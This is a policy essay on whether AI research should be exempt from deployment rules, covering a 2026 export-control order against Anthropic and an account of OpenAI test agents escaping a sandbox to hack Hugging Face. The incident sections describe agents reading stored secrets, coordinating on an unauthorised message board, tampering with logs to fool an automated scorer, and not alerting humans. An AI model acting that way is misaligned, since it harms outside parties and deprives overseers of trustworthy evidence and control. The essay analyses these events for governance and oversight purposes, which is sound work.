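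The rule did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the rule also excluded closed models trained with less computation than needed to match the best open model. As open models improved, the effective threshold could therefore have risen without any amendment.

The most important provision for internal use was an exemption for staff. A company headquartered in one of the favoured countries, which included the United States, needed no licence for deemed exports of weights to its permanent, regular employees. An American AI company could have let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights in California, but it would have needed a licence to send them to an office in Paris.

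The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and said it would issue a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. According to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* (2025), the replacement then appeared on the government's regulatory agenda as a framework for sharing AI technology with trusted partners. Formal repeal lagged behind the announcement, and in April 2026 the official text of the EAR still contained a provision on foreign-made model weights.

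### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted against a single company with an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation.

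Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter on June 12, shortly after Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within a foreign country. It also needed one to give access to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including one employed by Anthropic in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

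The order reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards. The bypass gave access to the models' full ability to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. Lutnick's letter cited a different concern, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

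The letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for a specific export when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The order went well beyond those countries, since it covered foreign persons of any nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement on every foreign person.

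Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Its technical staff met Commerce officials three days later to negotiate. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter made no exception for Fable 5.

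The department ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), and Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then Anthropic had added safeguards, but Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

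| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's American staff | Anthropic's foreign staff | Outside users |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12–26 | No licence needed | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for foreign users; Anthropic disabled both models for all customers |
| June 26–30 | No licence needed | Licence needed for Fable 5 only | Trusted partners could use Mythos 5 |
| From June 30 | No licence needed | No licence needed | Anthropic restored access on July 1 |

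In the table, "American" includes permanent residents and others whom the EAR do not class as foreign. The order therefore restricted internal use, but only by foreign staff. Anthropic could still let its American employees use both models for any purpose, including building the next one. Foreign staff do not seem to have been the department's main concern, since the second letter exempted them from the Mythos 5 restriction after two weeks, while most customers were still waiting.

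### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legal basis was uncertain because it treated using a model as exporting it. When someone in Toronto queries a model running in the United States, only the answer crosses the border. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, companies had relied widely on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given BIS authority over remote access, and this suggests that BIS did not already have it.

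Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument about foreign users inside the United States. A deemed export requires a release, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not release a technology, because it does not reveal the technology. A person who prompts Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

The department could respond that users can extract what a model knows through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the EAR expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule. The Harvard essay argues that if such laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

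The argument is weaker for employees who work directly with the weights, and the essay treats them separately. Someone with the weights and the architecture has the entire working model, so giving an employee that access probably releases technology. The department's case was therefore stronger against some of Anthropic's foreign engineers than against the customers who lost the service. An employee who uses the model only through a chat window or a coding agent is in much the same legal position as a customer.

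Even the argument about weights is incomplete, because export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify the item. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the directive a week later.

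### What a trigger based on access catches and misses

An access trigger avoids having to decide when research becomes deployment. It can apply as easily to a checkpoint saved this morning as to a model with paying customers, whether staff are running an experiment or drafting a sales contract. It is also easier to apply inside a company than outside. Anthropic could not quickly sort its customers by nationality, but an employer can find out the citizenship of its own staff and record who opens which files. An inspector could compare these records without understanding the research.

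However, an access trigger based on nationality has little to do with the main risks of internal use. If an agent weakens the safeguards on its successor, the damage is the same whether the engineer supervising it is American or French. Under the EAR, passing software or technology to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export. An American company whose staff are all American could therefore give a model every permission the company has, and set it to work on the next model, without exporting anything.

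Under the EAR, changing an item's end use or end user counts as a transfer, which may need a licence, but only within a foreign country. If a laboratory in London held controlled American weights for testing and then began using them to build a new model, it might have made a transfer even though the files had not moved. A laboratory in San Francisco could make the same change without any duty under this rule. A domestic version would come closer to regulating what a model does, but it would have to define uses precisely enough to tell when one had changed into another.

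The order to Anthropic was also a poor example of a trigger because the company could not have predicted it from any published test result or amount of computing power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and objected that it came after release, when customers already depended on the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. An "is informed" letter can stop an urgent danger quickly, but it is fast because it skips the steps that would tell other companies what they have to do.

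BIS could publish a threshold without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category on the control list, meant for items BIS has not finished classifying, once officials have identified the technical features that worry them. Companies could then check a model against those features before giving anyone access. The administration has instead relied on a framework that grew out of a June executive order on early government access to models. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system and noted that the government had still not published the framework or made clear which models it covers.

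## Whether the older line fits models used in-house

Drug, chemical and export law draw their lines in different places, but the case for treating research more lightly than products usually rests on four premises:

- Harm reaches outsiders mainly through products.
- Research is small, supervised and easy to stop.
- There is a visible moment when research ends.
- The thing under study does not itself do the research.

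If all four premises are true, a regulator can concentrate on products and miss little. If one is false, the exemption for research needs a better reason or stricter conditions, though research may still not need the same rules as products. The best evidence on whether the premises are true for AI comes from July 2026, when a model that OpenAI never meant to sell damaged another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

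OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve the public.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from initial access to one server to administrative access across several groups of machines. OpenAI disclosed on July 28 that they also used four accounts on other online services. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according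 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, running with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. On July 21, OpenAI called this second model "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, the company described it as "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. Only a few staff had used it, all for internal research.

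OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
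| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had broken in | Asked, as a Hugging Face customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert led to agents inside OpenAI's systems, and then to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face, and made its role public on July 21 |

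The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen some of that communication in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

### Whether harm comes mainly from products

The older laws rest only partly on this premise. A trial subject can die years before a drug goes on sale, so FDA oversight begins at the first dose. American chemical law requires warnings for laboratory staff. The premise fits bench research best, because a substance stays in the lab unless someone carries it out or its container fails.

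No one, including Hugging Face, could have been a customer for the model that did most of the damage. With safeguards removed by OpenAI, the research copy was also far more dangerous than the product for this kind of harm. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

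One could reply that this was a laboratory accident. Pilot plants explode and germs escape, yet lawmakers do not treat every laboratory like a company selling a product. Products still reach far more people than experiments do, and a single accident is weak evidence of how often others will happen.

But the Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* notes that the day before OpenAI admitted its role, it described another pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) mentions later disclosures that OpenAI's agents had probed government websites and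 gained access to an Australian Medicare portal.

Nobody has published a reliable rate. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) cites reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents, but these could include conduct much milder than a break-in. The premise still seems safe for a checkpoint that can only answer a researcher's questions in text, but it fails for a model that is good at hacking and has a route, intended or not, to a network.

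### Whether research is small, supervised and easy to stop

Drug and chemical laws require this as a condition of their exemptions, through small first trials, clinical holds and qualified supervisors.

The ExploitGym tests were large. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

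Supervision was also weak. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning (chain of thought) in many large training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. An agent fixing a routine bug for an engineer was therefore more likely to be monitored than an agent practising break-ins with its safeguards off. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to join, but Bot Mutiny quotes METR's finding that agents "did not attempt to notify humans". Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in.

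Once OpenAI decided to end the tests, it could do so within a day, but shutting down the models took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It then found one more checkpoint from the family, which it shut down on July 29. A company can shut down only the copies it knows about, and checkpoints are easy to copy and overlook.

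Defenders of the exemption can fairly answer that all of this can be fixed. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

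The claim about the monitoring system deserves some caution, because OpenAI had been improving its monitors with hindsight from this same incident. Still, nothing in the record suggests that close supervision was impossible. OpenAI had the tools but had not applied them to these tests. This is a good argument for an exemption with conditions, rather than one that covers work merely because a company calls it research. Supervision failed here even though OpenAI was among the companies best equipped in the world to provide it.

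### Whether research has a visible end

Some of the older lines depend on events that are easy to observe, such as a drug's first dose or a chemical's removal from the reaction vessel. Others depend on purpose, which is much harder to observe.

Everybody can see when a company releases a frontier model. But the main model in the Hugging Face incident was never going to be released, so a duty that began at release would never have applied to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises this problem for the EU's incident-reporting duty, which the article says applies only once a model is on the market.

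OpenAI's change of description shows how much could depend on a label. Between July 21 and July 28, the company went from calling the model "pre-release" to calling it a prototype never meant for release. It may just have been correcting a loose phrase in a hurried first announcement. But nobody outside the company could check what it had planned to do with the model, since a plan can change without any change to the model's weights.

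GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale while copies with reduced safeguards were subjects of an experiment, so the model was in both research and deployment at the same time.

Internal models also don't need a final version. Kwon and Casper point out that customers push companies towards scheduled releases and stable versions, and that this pressure is absent inside the company. Staff can keep training a model on private data and connecting it to other systems, with no obvious point at which to reassess it.

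The incident also poses a problem for people who want to regulate internal deployment. The agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, not writing software for OpenAI or helping to train its next model. A law that covered staff's everyday use of models but exempted safety evaluations would not have applied. A law meant to prevent this kind of harm has to cover some activities that are research by any ordinary definition.

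A defender of the older approach could say that lawmakers have never needed to define where research ends. They chose the first dose of a drug as the starting point because that is when a person can first get hurt, even though the research continues. An AI rule could likewise take effect at an event the company can date, such as giving a model network access or permission to change code. This answer works, but it gives up the premise that a company's research purpose is enough to keep the rule from applying. The rule would depend instead on exposure or permissions.

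### Whether the thing under study stays out of the research

The older laws hardly needed to state this premise because it was almost always true. A compound does not choose its own dose, write up the trial, or design its replacement.

Models now do much of this work. The Hugging Face incident was more troubling because the subjects of a test interfered with the evidence.

OpenAI at first thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to ExploitGym, but METR and Redwood found that by then the agents already had a way to produce an answer for any task. According to Forlini, they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could convince it that they had earned the answers legitimately. As part of this effort, they undertook a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The work was wasted because OpenAI's version of the scorer did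 not check how a model had reached its answer. But companies use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and if a model can alter the record, they may decide on false evidence.

Bad behaviour can also carry over from one experiment to the next. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings, and OpenAI's software sometimes rewarded them for it, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI had trained the main model in the same weeks that agents were using the unauthorised message board, and in July agents running that model built a new board. On July 19, a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A training mistake is harder to contain than a chemist's spoiled batch, because it can persist in the weights and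 in every model derived from them.

Kwon and Casper write that when one system can call on others, change their code and start training runs, no single check of inputs, outputs or periodic results captures the combined risk. They also note that internal use comes before external use, so choices that nobody outside the company can examine today help determine which products exist later.

A natural reply is that people still make the big decisions. Software has helped build software for decades, and nobody regulates compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run, as if they were researchers. Models also do valuable safety work. After the incident, OpenAI used its own models to search for weaknesses in its research systems. It also ran records of the attack through the automated reviewer that checks agents' actions in its products, and the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous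 steps.

This is a strong reason not to ban automated AI research, since that would remove some of the best tools for supervising models. It is a weaker reason to leave the work alone, because a model, unlike a compiler, could tamper with its own test results. Human control over the big decisions also depends on the evidence people receive, and agents now gather and analyse a growing share of it. This is the premise that fits AI worst, and drug and chemical law offer no ready substitute for it.

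### The case for keeping the line

There is still a case for the research exemption, and the best argument is that safety testers need the freedom to run models without a product's safeguards. To learn whether a model can break into a hospital network, a company has to let it attempt a break-in. If the law required those safeguards on every copy, tests would understate the danger, and a company might release a model it wrongly believed to be harmless.

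Officials came close to forcing this choice. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI on August 3 to stop testing advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it was controlling the work responsibly, according to Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. A long halt then could have left the company unsure what the most dangerous model it had built could do. But the attorneys general had asked only for a conditional pause, and the condition is hard to object to, because a test that attacks outsiders is itself unsafe.

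Broad duties would also cover many harmless experiments. Comparing two ways of cleaning a dataset endangers nobody, and requiring a permit for each comparison would mostly produce paperwork. Even well-targeted precautions slow research. OpenAI paused some training that summer, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

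OpenAI's new monitoring rule depends on how capable the model is and whether it can use tools, so it leaves out experiments with weak models or no tools. A legal duty could limit its burden in a similar way, by exempting harmless experiments without exempting all research.

A company also knows its staff and controls its computers. It can vet the people who use a model without safeguards, log what they do, and dismiss anyone who abuses it, which makes deliberate misuse less likely than among anonymous customers. But vetting staff does little about a model that goes beyond its instructions. In July, nobody misused a model. Control of the setting failed, and the agents took what OpenAI described as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

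### Whether existing law is enough

Existing law provides another argument for leaving the line where it is. Breaking into a computer is already illegal, and people who suffer harm can already sue, whether the model was a product or an experiment. The law can therefore punish real damage without defining deployment or burdening research that hurts nobody. This argument was tested in the months after the Hugging Face incident.

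Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it did not sue. It asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and the full records of what the agents had done. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, as of late July OpenAI had not publicly committed to providing either, and nothing compelled it to. The two companies were also investigating the incident together, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face's security staff special access to its models. A company in that position may have good reasons not to sue, even with a strong claim.

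On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke California's computer-crime law. The law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes such access. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It claims it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, campaigners and the public about the incident. That is a weak basis for a case about someone else's servers. LASST is also not seeking damages, so winning would not compensate Hugging Face.

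The other difficulty is proving knowledge. Since January 2026, a defendant in California cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but that rule doesn't establish what anyone at OpenAI knew. Lotz reports that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The warnings in May, June and early July support that allegation. OpenAI says it did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, after the break-in had ended. If a court requires knowledge of the particular intrusion, a company that monitors its research poorly could be in a better legal position than one that monitors it closely.

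LASST wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. That could make a second incident more costly for OpenAI. But much of what the injunction would forbid is already illegal, and it would raise the same question of whether the access was knowing.

State officials have more power to get information. In August, the 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face*, 2026). On August 24, Alabama issued a subpoena and opened an investigation into whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws. On September 18, Knowles (2026) reported in *Katherine Robertson* that OpenAI had not yet handed over everything the state wanted.

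The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken a similar route. On September 30 it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC used these demands, each more than 50 pages long, to request documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify.

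These demands may uncover much that the companies left out of their own accounts. OpenAI's technical report, for example, omits the instructions that its researchers gave the agents, and METR and Redwood examined only the events of July 7 to 13. But consumer-protection law is mainly useful if a company misled its customers about safety or treated them unfairly, so it is a poor fit for a model that had no consumers. A company that had promised nothing about its internal tests would be harder to accuse of deception, even if those tests were reckless.

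Only a few of the official actions address future conduct. On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, in a lawsuit the state had filed in June, before the break-in. In October, a federal task force that the FTC's chair helps lead announced that AI companies must report and remedy incidents immediately. It was responding to what Curi describes as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Even a duty to report an incident applies only after something has gone wrong and the company has noticed.

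Existing law can therefore cover some of the harm from research, and the threat of liability gives companies a reason to be careful. The law worked as well as it did in this case because the agents damaged an outside company that noticed and announced the intrusion. If the agents had quietly weakened the safeguards on OpenAI's next model, there would have been no obvious plaintiff, and probably nobody outside OpenAI would have known to send a subpoena.

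## Five ways to define deployment, tested on hard cases

AI companies and lawmakers do not agree on what "deployment" means. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as sources of risk, which implies that use and deployment are different. Stix and colleagues note that Colorado's 2024 AI law defined "deploy" as using a high-risk AI system.

Most proposals rest on one of five events:

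- Custody: a copy of the model leaves the company's control.
- Access: someone outside the company can use the model, wherever it runs.
- Reliance: the company depends on work that the model does.
- Purpose: the company's aim shifts from scientific research to making or improving products.
- Output: something the model produced reaches outsiders, even if they never use the model.

### Who uses each definition

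The word "custody" comes from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. According to Kwon and Casper, the bill defines deploying as releasing a model or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Taken literally, custody depends on who holds the weights, so a company that sells access through an API but keeps the weights would never deploy anything. The bill avoids this result by also covering access, but the literal version is worth testing separately because a company cannot recall weights once others have copies.

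California and New York define deployment by access. Under both states' frontier AI laws, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, though separate provisions deal with internal use. Stix and colleagues' definition of internal deployment requires the opposite, that only the developer can use the model. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, allows some outside access before deployment begins. Its category of "closed development" includes models that a few outsiders are testing.

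Reliance is closest to the approach in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026), which counts a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" that materially shape the company's research, development or operational infrastructure. Examples include writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core systems. The paper rejects the requirement that a model be used only inside the company, because for most risks it does not matter whether customers can use it too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) handles the overlap with released models by counting their in-house versions if these have enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

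The purpose definition comes from the EU AI Act, which exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The Act does not say what makes research scientific. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, finds two criteria in REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Scientific research happens on a laboratory scale under controlled conditions, and it does not aim at a product. His examples of scientific research include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the problem. Making better use of chips, or fixing weaknesses in current systems, would be product research.

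The EU AI Act also has a version of the output definition, but it concerns national borders. The Act applies to companies outside the EU if someone uses their systems' output in the EU. In Pistillo's example, a company runs a research model abroad and shares the results with its own staff in the EU, so the output crosses the border without leaving the company. The EU's rule on diagnostic tests is closer to the output definition used here, since it covers a laboratory that keeps a test in-house and sells the results.

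### The seven cases

The answers depend on details, so each case needs a few:

- Safety evaluation: staff run a new checkpoint in a sandbox with its safeguards off, and keep only the scores and logs.
- Training code: a checkpoint writes code that engineers use to train its successor.
- Overnight agents: agents work through a queue of mixed tasks on company servers while nobody watches.
- Research prototype: the company built the model for experiments and never meant to sell it.
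- Office assistant: a model summarises meetings and drafts contracts for staff.
- Contractors and testers: people who are not employees use an unreleased model through an interface.
- Training a public model: a large unreleased model writes the examples from which a smaller public model learns.

| Case | Custody | Access | Reliance | Purpose | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | No | No | No | Yes, if the model is for sale | No |
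| Training code | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not while the successor stays in-house |
| Overnight agents | No | No | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Research prototype | No | No | No | Depends on the research | No |
| Office assistant | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a draft goes to a customer |
| Contractors and testers | No | Testers yes; contractors unclear | Depends on their work | Depends on their work | Testers yes; contractors unclear |
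| Training a public model | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only if indirect effects count |

### Where the definitions disagree

None of the seven cases counts as deployment under the custody definition, and only one does under the access definition. Both definitions depend on who has the model, but most of the cases differ in what the model is doing.

The choice of definition can also change the date of deployment by weeks. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Under the access definition, deployment began on April 7, when Anthropic announced the model and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners access to it. Under the reliance definition, it probably began earlier, because Anthropic described the model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", in a report that Charnock and colleagues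 quote. The public record does not show when in those six weeks Anthropic began to rely on it.

Even the access definition, which looks the easiest to apply, requires deciding who counts as an outsider. Stix and colleagues' definition limits internal deployment to the developing organisation, but their list of possible internal users includes contractors and outside participants in testing programmes. If contractors count as insiders, a company could give a model to thousands of people without deploying it, as long as they were all under contract. But if testers count as outsiders, inviting a single independent expert to look for dangers could trigger every duty that comes with deployment, which would discourage companies from seeking outside scrutiny. Partnership on AI's category avoids the second problem, but someone would have to check that the testers were really testing.

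People who agree that internal work should count still disagree about the office assistant. A plain reliance definition covers it because the company relies on it. Charnock and colleagues' narrower list would normally leave it out, along with much other clerical work, because drafting a sales contract does not shape AI research or infrastructure. Their list also has a gap in safety evaluations. Grading another model's test is a privileged task, but models taking a test, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, are not obviously doing any work for the company.

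Only the purpose definition could cover that kind of evaluation, and even it might not. Testing a future product is part of developing it, but a properly sealed sandbox provides the controlled conditions that Pistillo associates with science, so his two criteria conflict.

The definitions can also conflict over prototypes. OpenAI says it never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident. But it had trained that model for persistence and teamwork, and Pistillo would classify research that enhances AI capabilities as product research. Work on a small model with a deliberate flaw would count as scientific research. A company's plan not to sell a model therefore does not settle whether the research is scientific.

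Pistillo accepts that purpose alone may leave the distinction "hazy and unclear", since general discoveries can end up in products. Suppose a research model finds a better way to train networks in March, and the company uses that method for its next product in September. The research looked scientific at the time, and a regulator could hardly apply duties to it six months later. Scale does not solve this either, since, as Pistillo points out, the Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific experiment.

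The output definition has trouble with indirect effects. Customers of the smaller public model never see the examples that the unreleased model wrote, but those examples shaped the product they use. Faults could spread this way. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which models passed on behavioural traits through hidden signals in the data they generated. If the law ignored indirect effects, a company could keep its strongest model in-house indefinitely while selling models that had learned from it. But a law that counted them would also cover training code once the successor went on sale, along with almost anything else a model did to help build a product.

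The overnight agents are risky because they can act for hours before anyone notices a mistake, but none of the five definitions depends on supervision. The agents might be repairing a training run the company relies on or repeating an old experiment that nobody needs. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose whether models generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. That information would help a regulator judge the danger whether or not the work counted as deployment.

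### Judging a model by what it does

Kwon and Casper also set out the option of basing duties on a model's function, regardless of what the company calls the project. A model that speeds up work on its successor is a working tool, even though the company's organisation chart places it under research. Under a functional test, duties could start if the model does consequential work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards.

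This definition is broader than the reliance definition because any one of the three conditions could be enough. It would cover the checkpoint that writes training code and the model that generates training data. It would also cover the safety evaluation, because the safeguards are off, so it would have applied to OpenAI's tests in July. Overnight agents would qualify if they could change important systems. The office assistant is still borderline, since people could disagree about whether its work is consequential.

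The condition about safeguards could be too broad. A tiny model built to study how networks store information may have no safeguards because it is too weak to need any. A workable test would have to exclude such models, perhaps by applying only to frontier models.

The main weakness of the test, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge, is that it depends on facts the company reports and regulators cannot easily verify. These include which teams rely on the model, what systems it can reach and which safeguards are off. A company that would have called a project "research" to avoid the rules could instead call the work "inconsequential".

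A functional test is still easier to check than a label. Permission settings, code histories and safeguard configurations leave records, so an inspector who obtained them could show that a report was false. It is much harder to prove that a company secretly intended to sell a prototype. Of the three conditions, reliance is the hardest to check because it is partly a judgement about how people work, while access and safeguards are technical settings. A useful proxy for reliance is the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, which is on Charnock and colleagues' list of disclosures. If experts review few of a model's changes, the company is relying on it heavily, even if its managers say otherwise.

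Records only help if the regulator can get them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator may need details of a model's use to show that the law applies, but have no power to demand them until it has shown this. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that others can later hold against them. That is some deterrent, but only if the truth eventually comes out, and outsiders have few chances to discover it when a model never leaves the company.

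Kwon and Casper also consider a mechanical rule, such as imposing duties once the total computation a company uses to run a model passes a limit. This would be harder to evade and would not require anyone to decide what counts as consequential. But a harmless assistant that summarises thousands of meetings could reach the limit long before an agent that can break into a server in one night.

### When a trial becomes a habit

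All these definitions are harder to apply when deployment happens gradually, as it may inside a company. Suppose an engineer tries a new checkpoint on ten old bugs and discards the answers. The results are good, so the next week she uses two of the model's fixes after reading them line by line. A month later, her team lets the model submit small fixes by itself, with a quick human check. By the end of the quarter, nobody reads the small fixes, and the colleague who used to write them has moved to another project. The company now depends on the model, although no manager decided to deploy it.

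The model may be changing at the same time, because staff can keep training it and connecting it to other systems. Kwon and Casper point out that staff can also adapt copies of it for different jobs, so one evaluated checkpoint can become a dozen variants that nobody has evaluated. If the law requires a new assessment only after a "material" change, and the company decides what is material, the company can truthfully describe each change as minor even when the combined change is large.

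A company can set a clear deployment date. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend, before opening it to wide internal use. A testing period like this is easy to record and gives staff a chance to stop before wider use begins. It is less useful for tracking how use changes afterward, since staff who start by asking the model questions may be letting it run experiments a month later.

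Charnock and colleagues doubt that internal use offers natural moments for reporting. They propose that companies report after any significant change in how they use internal models, and at least every 90 days. To decide what is significant, they point to Delaney and colleagues' idea that a company should update its report when something invalidates its safety case, the documented argument that its use of the model is safe. If the safety case depended on a person reading every change to the training code, the company would have to report once people stopped doing so. Charnock and colleagues would also require a report on any new kind of privileged task, even if the company thought the overall risk was the same.

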